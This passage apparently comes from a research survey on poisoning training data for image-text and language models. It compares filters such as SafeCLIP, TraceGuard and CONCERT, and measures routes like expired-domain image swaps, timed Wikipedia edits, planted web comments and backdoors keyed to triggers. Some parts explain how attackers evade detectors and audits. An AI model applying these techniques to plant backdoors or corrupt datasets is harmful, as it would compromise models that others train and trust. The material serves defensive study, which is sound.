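In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the same detector removed only 7.4% of the poison on average, and none from the targeted attack. They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is dataset size, since a model trained on 100,000 pairs may not have learned to separate the poison as clearly as one trained on 2.3 million.

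Most of the detector's computing time goes to training the model that supplies the embeddings. This took about 100 GPU-hours, while scoring Conceptual Captions took 15 minutes on four GPUs. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and alters the training loss to make poisoned pictures look less like outliers. The detector did even better against this attack, but someone who only publishes web pages cannot change the loss. Such an attacker would have to choose pictures that end up in crowded regions, and the test did not cover this.

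An older family of detectors looks for a direction in which the poison adds variance, the same idea Diakonikolas and Kane use to protect an average. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced this approach for backdoors. The defender finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags the examples furthest along it. SPECTRE (2021) first robustly estimates how the clean data vary, to make the poison's contribution stand out more.

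Later attacks sometimes evaded these methods. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports that the spectral score did not clearly separate 500 poisoned examples from 5,000 clean ones. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

SPECTRE also examines one class at a time, which is impossible with web captions because they have no class labels. Three hundred poisoned pictures make up 10% of a class with 2,700 clean ones, but only 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million pairs without classes. Even in the idealised calculation for 512 dimensions, a group that small adds only about 5% to the variance in its direction.

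### Sorting pairs into safe and risky during training

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces SafeCLIP, which filters data during training. SafeCLIP still relies on the similarity between a picture and its own text, but it computes that similarity with the model being trained, after a first stage that compares pictures only with pictures and texts only with texts.

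SafeCLIP first trains the model for five passes through the data to place similar pictures together and, separately, similar texts. A picture of a lighthouse with a windmill caption ends up among other lighthouses, while its caption ends up among texts about windmills. One more pass links groups of pictures to groups of texts, at a learning rate so low that any single pair has little effect. SafeCLIP then fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarity scores between pictures and their captions, and calls a pair safe if its probability of belonging to the higher-scoring curve is above 0.9.

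SafeCLIP uses only the safe pairs to train the model to match pictures with texts. The model also trains on the risky pairs, but on their pictures and texts separately. After each pass, SafeCLIP scores all the pairs again and adds about 1% of the data to the safe set.

In a dataset of a million pairs with 0.05% poison, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data, and about 0.0004% of that set was poisoned. On Conceptual Captions, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 94% to 0%, and four kinds of backdoor attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. Average accuracy on ten other datasets was about the same as with ordinary training.

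The evidence that SafeCLIP filters out marked pairs with true captions is weaker. When Yang and colleagues marked pictures of the target category and gave them correct captions, SafeCLIP put 94.5% of these pairs in the risky set. But it put about 89% of all pairs there at that stage, so it was only about half as likely to classify a marked pair as safe as an ordinary one. The attack still failed, at least when tested with a classifier trained on the picture embeddings. In a longer run, the safe set grew to 80% of the data, so most pairs that look ordinary must eventually enter it.

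Huang and colleagues had less success with SafeCLIP. It stopped the patch backdoor with false captions, but the success rate was still 20% for the patch backdoor with true captions, 54.5% for the photo-filter trigger and 100% for the targeted attack. Their targeted attack used about 230 poisoned pairs for a single picture, while Yang and colleagues used about 94 for each of 16 pictures, so the heavier repetition may explain the difference in results.

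SafeCLIP also did badly in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where it reduced ordinary performance by more than 50 points for several attacks. The benchmark's datasets had about 100,000 pairs, and in SafeCLIP's own tests it separated poison from clean data less well at that size than at a million.

### The six features of TraceGuard

Li and colleagues argue that a small group of poisoned pairs can succeed only by pushing the model in a common direction, so they designed TraceGuard to look for signs of this in the data before training. It uses the public CLIP model ViT-B/32 to find each example's ten nearest neighbours, once among the pictures and once among the texts, then computes six features.

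| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar the example's text is to the texts of its ten nearest pictures | low |
| Text-to-image support | How similar its picture is to the pictures of its ten nearest texts | low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether picture neighbours and text neighbours lead to different parts of the data | high |
| Support gap | How much the similarity to its neighbours drops from one medium to the other | high |
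| Phrase frequency | The share of the dataset that contains the example's most common phrase | high |
| Erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises if one phrase is deleted | high |

If a picture of a lighthouse is captioned "an old windmill in a field", the nearest pictures show other lighthouses and have captions about lighthouses. Image-to-text support is therefore low, and deleting "windmill" from the caption should raise it.

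Neighbour disagreement has an exact definition. Let P_x be the table of probabilities for moving from each example to one of its picture neighbours, and P_y the same table for text neighbours. The disagreement for example i is

‖(P_x P_y)_i − (P_y P_x)_i‖,

the difference between where one ends up after a picture step followed by a text step and after the same steps in reverse. It is large if the picture belongs to one subject and the text to another.

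No single feature works against every attack. At a threshold that flags 5% of the clean examples, neighbour disagreement catches 90% of the Shadowcast poison but only 16% of the BadCLIP poison. The best single feature against BadCLIP, phrase frequency, catches 28%.

### How TraceGuard decides what to remove

TraceGuard uses the features to rank the examples in five ways. One ranking combines the two support features, another uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the other three score each example by the most suspicious of several features. Each example then gets a count aᵢ, from 0 to 5, of the rankings that place it in their top 10%. The average count is about 0.5.

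The method selects the ranking whose top examples most often have high counts and tries to cut it at the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%. For a cut at share p, the contrast c(p) is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Among cuts with a contrast of at least 1, TraceGuard chooses the one with the highest value of

p · (c(p) − 2).

Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 3.5 and the rest average 0.34. The contrast is 3.16, and the value is 0.05 × (3.16 − 2) = 0.058. If the top 10% average only 2.6 and the rest 0.27, the value is 0.1 × (2.33 − 2) = 0.033. TraceGuard cuts at 5% because the value is higher there, so the defender doesn't have to know how much poison there is.

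A second stage can replace this first selection. If an otherwise uncommon phrase appears in a large enough share of the selected examples, TraceGuard gathers every example that contains it, including those far down the ranking. Otherwise, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking followed by a sharp drop in the feature's value. If the group found either way has enough contrast, TraceGuard removes that group instead. Against the MP-Nav attack, this stage raised recall from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean examples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

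Across the 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. VDC removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean examples. The similarity filter removed 36.5% of the poison. Against models trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 configurations and at most 10% of the time in 17.

TraceGuard reduced the success rate of BadCLIP++ from 89% to 4%. Removing the same number of examples at random left it at 89%, so the benefit did not come from having less data. Filtering lowered ordinary performance in a few cases, such as Shadowcast, where performance fell from 90% to 72%. Discarding clean examples did not cause that loss, since removing only the poison lowered performance to 69.5%.

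### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues tested their own method, TraceGuard, unusually hard and found several ways it failed. In one test, an attacker who knew about TraceGuard rewrote the target text in two, four or eight different ways to avoid repeated phrases. TraceGuard still caught all the poisoned examples from BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, using just two wordings lowered recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without a filter, the rewritten attack succeeded 34% of the time and the original 26%, so the rewriting did not seem to weaken the attack, though these rates varied a lot between training runs.

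The test of contamination rates is more relevant to an attacker with a tiny share of the data. TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ pair at 20% poison but missed them all at the four nonzero rates below 5%, even though it removed 10% of each dataset. These misses are hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where it caught every BadCLIP++ pair although they seem to have made up only about 0.3% of the data. The rate test drew new samples of clean and poisoned examples, so success apparently depends on details of the dataset that a defender cannot see.

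There is also reason to expect TraceGuard to have trouble at much lower poisoning rates. The smallest cut it tries is 1% of the dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is 1,000 examples, and 300 poisoned pairs could make up almost a third of them. In a dataset of a billion, it is 10 million examples. An attacker who controls one pair in a million would have 1,000 pairs, at most one in ten thousand of the selected examples. Their shared phrase could not cover a large part of the selection, so ordinary oddities in the data would determine which ranking TraceGuard uses. It might still remove the poisoned pairs if they ranked high enough, or find them through a sharp drop in a feature, but the agreement it relies on would mostly come from clean data.

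If one pair in ten thousand were poisoned, a billion pairs would contain 100,000 poisoned ones. Even at its average recall, TraceGuard would miss 1,600 of these. It would also discard about 54 million clean pairs, roughly 550 for each poisoned pair it caught. The 1,600 missed pairs are plenty for an attack on a few rare subjects.

TraceGuard also removes examples from poison-free data. It discarded 5% of a sample of Conceptual Captions, 5% and 10% of two samples from COCO (a collection of captioned photographs), and 20% of a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from Conceptual Captions but about 6% to 7% of those from COCO. It removes clean data partly because it falls back on the smallest cut when no cut has enough contrast, so it always removes something. A defender therefore can't take a large removal as a sign of an attack, and may lose much of one source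 without noticing.

TraceGuard's results also depend on the encoder. With CLIP's ResNet-50 version, it caught all the BadCLIP++ poison and none of the C² poison. With ViT-B/16, it caught 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison and 99.6% of the C² poison. When the researchers put four attacks into one dataset, it caught at least 90% of the poison from three of them and less than 1% from BadCLIP++. An attacker might be able to plant a conspicuous group of pairs so that the filter misses another group, though nobody has tested this.

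The largest dataset in the benchmark, with about 592,000 examples, took three to four hours to process. Processing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples. At the same speed, a billion examples would take around eight months, although a builder could divide much of the work among machines.

### Checking suppliers and asking a second selector

Ren and colleagues, who showed how an attacker can make a selector concentrate poison, also propose a defence called CONCERT. They tested it on instruction-response pairs for language models, with 6% to 9% of the pairs poisoned. It has two parts, and neither needs examples of poison.

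The first part audits suppliers. Suppose the selector keeps k of the N records in a pool. If a supplier's n records are no better or worse than average, the number selected from them should follow a hypergeometric distribution, as if the k records were drawn from the pool at random. The audit computes the probability, under that distribution, of a count at least as high as the one observed. It flags the supplier if that probability is very small after correcting for the number of suppliers tested.

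In the insecure-code experiment, for example, 93 of the pool's 1,488 records were poisoned. The selector DEITA kept 223 records, including all 93 poisoned ones, whereas random selection would have kept about 14 of them. If a single supplier had delivered exactly those 93 records, the probability of all of them being kept by chance would be below one in 10⁸⁰. A supplier can also stand out because its data are good, so Ren and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for review, not as proof of an attack.

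The audit becomes much weaker if the attacker splits the poison among several suppliers, because each supplier's excess is then easier to attribute to chance. With six suppliers, the audit detected 28.5% of the false-fact cases and 17% of the insecure-code cases under the stricter of two corrections, and 48% and 34% respectively under the more lenient one.

On the web, the suppliers would be websites, and an attacker could easily split poisoned pairs among many of them. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of all pairs, and the audit covers a million sites with a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm. If a site has 13 pairs, the probability that all of them pass by chance is 0.3¹³, or about 1.6 in ten million. That is still too high for the audit to flag the site after correcting for a million tests, so an attacker with 1,000 pairs could avoid detection by spreading them over 77 sites, with 13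 or fewer per site. The audit also cannot detect poisoned pairs that pass about as often as clean ones, as most of the matching poison did in the similarity-filter benchmark.

The second part of CONCERT asks two selectors instead of one. It ranks all records with the current selector, then adds the available selector whose ranking differs most. If r₁ and r₂ are a record's positions in the two rankings, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, CONCERT gives it the score

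g = max(r₁, r₂)

and keeps the k records with the lowest g. A record in the top 2% for one selector but only the top 60% for the other scores 0.60, so either selector can veto it. This guarantees that every record kept ranks at least as high as a certain cutoff in both lists. Poison that both selectors like can still get in.

| | One selector | CONCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment factor, false facts | 3.59 | 0.67 |
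| Enrichment factor, insecure code | 6.67 | 0 |
| Insecure answers out of 90 (one training run) | 56 | 0 |

The damage from false facts fell by 75% in a comparison with one training run per condition, though about 50 of the 500 false-fact records still got through. CONCERT kept roughly 90% to 96% of the good clean records that the first selector would have chosen, whereas switching entirely to the other selector kept only 51% to 60%.

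Anyone can work out which second selector CONCERT will use, so Ren and colleagues gave the attacker this knowledge. The attacker prepared up to 32 versions of each poisoned record and submitted the one with the best combined score. CONCERT still admitted no insecure code, and the enrichment factor for false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56 in a weaker pool of poison. But all the versions were written without the second selector in mind, and Ren and colleagues did not test an attacker who writes new versions to score well on both selectors.

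For image-text pairs, a dataset builder could apply the same rule with two scoring models of different designs. This would probably help against pictures altered to fool one design, but less against those altered to fool several models at once. Either model would be unlikely to reject a correctly captioned picture of a windmill with a printed mark.

### Votes among models trained on separate data

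All the defences so far depend on recognising something about the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. A fixed rule based on each training example's content assigns it to one of k models, which then vote, so an added example can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on the lighthouse picture, with 70 votes for "lighthouse" and 30 for "windmill", a lead of 40. In the worst case, each added example switches one vote from "lighthouse" to "windmill", which reduces the lead by two.

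| Poisoned examples added | Lighthouse | Windmill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | lighthouse |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | lighthouse |
| 19 | 51 | 49 | lighthouse |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | tie |
| 21 | 49 | 51 | windmill |

The answer is therefore safe against any 19 added examples, or any 20 if ties go to "lighthouse". In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list. Altering an existing example counts as deleting one and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only nine altered examples, or ten if ties go to "lighthouse". If the 30 opposing votes were split evenly between two other labels, the lead would be 55 and the answer would be safe against 27 additions.

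The same guarantee covers backdoors, because the models vote on a picture with a trigger as they would on any other picture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained without poisoned data.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. Nine is about 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set, so on this small dataset the method protects at least half of the test pictures from an attacker who supplies one training example in ten thousand.

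Later methods divide the data among the models differently. In one variant, bagging, each model trains on its own random sample, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the models' training sets overlap in a planned way.

For large-scale pretraining, the method needs too many models. Even if all k models agree, the vote can withstand fewer than k/2 added examples. In a dataset of N pairs, an attacker who controls a share ε adds εN, so k must be greater than 2εN, and each model gets fewer than

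N/k < 1/(2ε)

pairs on average. This limit does not depend on how large the dataset is. It is 5,000 pairs per model if one pair in ten thousand is poisoned, and 500,000 if one in a million is. For a billion pairs, the defender would need more than 200,000 models in the first case and more than 2,000 in the second.

Splitting the data does not in itself increase the total computation needed for training, because each model trains only on its own part, but models trained on so little data perform poorly. In DataComp, the best ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% with the largest pool to 29.7% with a pool one hundredth the size, though the smaller run also used only about a thousandth of the computing time. Giving 2,001 models as much computation as DataComp's largest one would take about 82 million GPU-hours instead of 41,000, and each would still see only its own part of the data. Every later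 query would also have to run through all the models. Many users also want CLIP's embeddings rather than a label, and there is no simple way to vote on embeddings from separately trained models, because each model arranges them differently.

A cleverer voting scheme may not help much. Wang and colleagues argue that if their conjecture about poisoning limits is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Rare subjects remain difficult for partition voting. If only five of a billion pairs name the lighthouse correctly, at most five of the 2,001 models are trained on its correct name. The others have to predict it from related pictures, and the certificate guarantees only that poison cannot change the result of the vote, not that the result is correct.

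## Measurements of how poison reaches real training sets

Most of the experiments so far began with the poison already in the data, but a real attacker first has to get it there. Researchers have measured how easily an attacker could do this for image-text datasets and, in more detail, for the text used to train language models. One route avoids the similarity filter because the attacker acts after the dataset builder has run it.

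### Pictures that change after scoring

Most large image-text datasets don't include the images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of captions and web addresses, because distributing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after LAION computed the similarity scores.

Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builder and its users see different pictures at the same address. Suppose LAION's crawler found a photograph of a windmill with the caption "an old windmill in a field", and the pair scored 0.31. The website's owner later stops paying for the domain name, and an attacker buys it and puts the lighthouse photograph at the old address. Users now download the lighthouse with the windmill caption. That pair would score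 about 0.17 and fail the cutoff, but nobody scores it again, so its survival probability is 1 however strict the filter was.

To measure how much of each dataset was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name from two locations in May 2022 and again in August. They called a domain expired if all four lookups found no record of it, then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table gives the results for four datasets, with minimum values in the last two columns.

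| Dataset | Pairs | Pictures on expired domains | Pictures an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B, English (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

The estimate of $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M covers one year at 2023 prices and assumes that the attacker first buys the domains with the lowest cost per picture. The same sum would have bought 0.01% of COYO-700M, which was vulnerable on the day it came out because some of its domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

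The download figures come from a second measurement. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests sent to them. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. Over six months, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so they poisoned nothing.

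An attacker who buys domains cannot write new captions, but can choose which existing captions to pair with new images. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough to poison a model. For each of ten ImageNet categories, they found 1,000 images on buyable domains whose captions contained the category's name. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated photograph. They also paired ten other harmless pictures with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter reject those pictures. They then trained one CLIP model on the altered dataset. The model assigned six of the ten photographs to the false category, and the safety filter rejected nine of the ten harmless pictures.

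The poison for each target made up one pair in 400,000, or 0.00025% of the data. The 60% success rate comes from only ten targets and one trained model, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. But the test used a real web dataset more than a hundred times the size of Conceptual Captions, and the captions it used had all passed LAION's filter with their original pictures.

A related attack edits a page just before a dataset builder copies it. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when Wikipedia would copy a given article. They estimate that an attacker who timed edits this way could get malicious text into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles before volunteers removed it. This poison is in the data before filtering, so a filter has a chance to catch it.

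### Checksums and a second scoring

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is a checksum, such as the image hashes that came with the DataComp pool. Discarding every download whose hash differs stops later swaps completely, but it removes many harmless pictures too, because a website that resizes or recompresses a picture changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so strict checking would have discarded 62% of the available pictures. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep most of these, but attackers can design pictures to fool them.

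The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing and so reveals no flaw in those protections. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, have since added hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash check for img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older face datasets did have them, but nearly all the download programs people had written for those datasets ignored the hashes.

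Users could instead rerun the similarity filter on the pictures they download. A resized windmill would still match its caption, so this would discard far fewer harmless pictures than a checksum would. It would also take little computation. Scoring every pair once takes roughly 1% of the computation needed to train a model of the same size for 32 passes through the data, as in the LAION-400M test.

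Carlini and colleagues did not test scoring the pairs again, but it would probably have removed most of their poison, which paired photographs with unrelated captions. It would not stop an attacker who served a picture that fits the old caption, such as a real windmill with a printed mark. Rescoring removes the advantage of split-view poisoning but leaves the attacker with the same options as someone whose pairs were in the original crawl.

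A user who has the original embeddings could also check whether each picture's embedding has changed, but it is hard to choose how much change to allow. By August 2022, nine months after LAION-400M's release, the embeddings of 183 million of its pictures had a cosine similarity below 0.99 to the originals. Rejecting all of these pictures would remove 45% of the dataset.

For web data in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. This would make an attack more expensive but would also remove many legitimate pairs about rare subjects, which may appear on only one or two sites and are already the easiest to attack.

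### From a web comment to a training corpus

Someone who doesn't own a website can still add text to it by posting a comment. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in the training data of a language model. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of getting through each stage:

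P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. For the others, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the copies through the published software for Dolma 3, an open text corpus. The table shows what happens to a million randomly chosen pages during the process.

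| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

After extraction, the rule-based filters removed the most pages. They reject pages that come from blocked addresses, have an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or repetitions. The language filters require a page to look like English and contain at least two common English words. The quality classifier then scores the whole page and applies a cutoff that depends on the topic. Removing duplicate pages did not affect the result.

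These filters did little to detect the planted text itself. All the filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so most pages failed for other reasons. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds to make them more likely to pass, but survival did not rise significantly. This makes sense if the rest of the page mostly decides the outcome. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, by contrast, attackers wrote whole records and could raise their scores a great deal.

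The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds, so an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. The 0.13% is probably too high, because it treats every page with comments as open to new ones. Only about 23% of such pages had forms that anyone could use without an account, and counting only those pages would lower the chance to 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further, but Graf and colleagues did not measure by how much because they posted nothing on live websites.

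Poison that gets into the corpus is not guaranteed to have a lasting effect either. The researchers trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.001% of the training text poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, 11.2 percentage points more than a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.3 points. Many people use CLIP models without further training, so they have no similar step that might weaken the poison.

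For image-text data, the same kind of calculation would be

P(included) = P(pair is on a crawled page) × P(crawler extracts it) × P(it passes the other filters) × S_p,

where S_p is the probability of passing the similarity filter. Earlier experiments give some idea of S_p, which is low for most mismatched pairs and close to the rate for clean pairs for many matching ones. HalfLife does not supply the other factors. A text comment usually adds no picture, and Dolma's classifier scores a whole page of text, while a similarity filter scores a single picture with its caption. An attacker who writes both the picture and the caption controls everything the similarity filter sees, so this attacker may gain more from adapting to the filter than a commenter does.

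Graf and colleagues also examined over a million advertising slots and found no advertiser's text in the page code that Common Crawl saves, so buying advertisements would not poison a text corpus built from it. They found image banners in about 0.15% of the slots but did not examine whether these could enter an image-text dataset.

### Whether the number or the share matters

How much poison a filter has to remove depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data. The best evidence on this comes from language models.

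In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and the effect survived later training on clean conversations. An attack meant to make the models answer harmful requests did not survive that training even when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned.

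Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, again to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

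The two studies' results are consistent. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% is a million tokens, about as much text as 600 of the documents Souly and colleagues used. The next lower rate Zhang and colleagues tested, 0.0001%, corresponds to about 60 of those documents, and the attack no longer clearly worked at that rate.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models that were already trained. In one fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison. But continued training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether their pretraining attacks would survive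 realistic post-training.

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behavior the attacker wants to teach. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tested a backdoor in a model that uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to teach models a harmful action that had to survive several later stages of training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any model size. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. They ran each of these low-dose experiments only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 250 is clearly not a universal threshold.

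The poisoned share of the training data still matters for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text when part of their training data was corrupted. The damage followed a power law, roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted fraction and C and a varied with model size and training time. Diluting the poison reduces this kind of damage, but it did not stop the backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

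No comparable scaling study seems to exist for CLIP-style models. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed in some of their early tests, but only in datasets of up to a few million pairs. Yao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but kept the poisoned share fixed, so the number of poisoned pairs grew too. In their separate test on a noisier collection of web pictures, the attack's success stopped rising at 35 poisoned pairs per target picture.

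The LAION-400M test also doesn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs or their number. Carlini and colleagues tried only 1,000 poisoned pairs per target, or 2.5 per million, and succeeded 60% of the time. Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with one per million in a much smaller dataset. Matching that 40% in LAION-400M would take about 400 pairs if only the share matters and three if only the number matters, and the result with 1,000 is consistent with both. To find out which matters, someone would have to train CLIP models on datasets of, say, 10 million, 100 million and a billion pairs with the same few poisoned pairs in each.

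The answer would change what a dataset builder should require from a filter. The table shows the recall at which a filter would leave exactly 250 or exactly three poisoned pairs in a pool of a billion. Both counts are illustrative, because nobody has established a threshold number of poisoned pairs for CLIP at this scale.

| Poison in the pool | Poisoned pairs | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 3 |
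|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 75% | 99.7% |
| One in ten thousand | 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.997% |

A filter that removes poisoned and clean pairs at the same rate reduces the number of poisoned pairs but not their share of the data, so it helps if an attack's success depends only on the number, but not if it depends only on the share.

### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out a split-view attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, they checked the domains with more than ten pictures and found one. A company that buys unused domain names had acquired it and answered every request with an advertisement. Two other domains looked suspicious, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily and their owners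 had not changed.

By August 2022, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M were serving at least one changed picture. In a sample of a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, some were for sale and others had removed their pictures, but none appeared malicious.

This is fairly good evidence against a large attack through bought domains before that date. It is much weaker evidence against a small one, because the sample covered only about one in a thousand of the affected domains, and an attack spread over ten small domains would probably have escaped it. For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the embeddings of the original pictures, so they could have missed a picture altered in a way that left its embedding almost unchanged. The search also could not find poison that was on a page before the crawler first visited, since that page would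 not have changed.

An attack could also stay hidden after training, since ordinary accuracy tests would miss it. Even the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in Conceptual Captions went unreported for seven years after the dataset's release.
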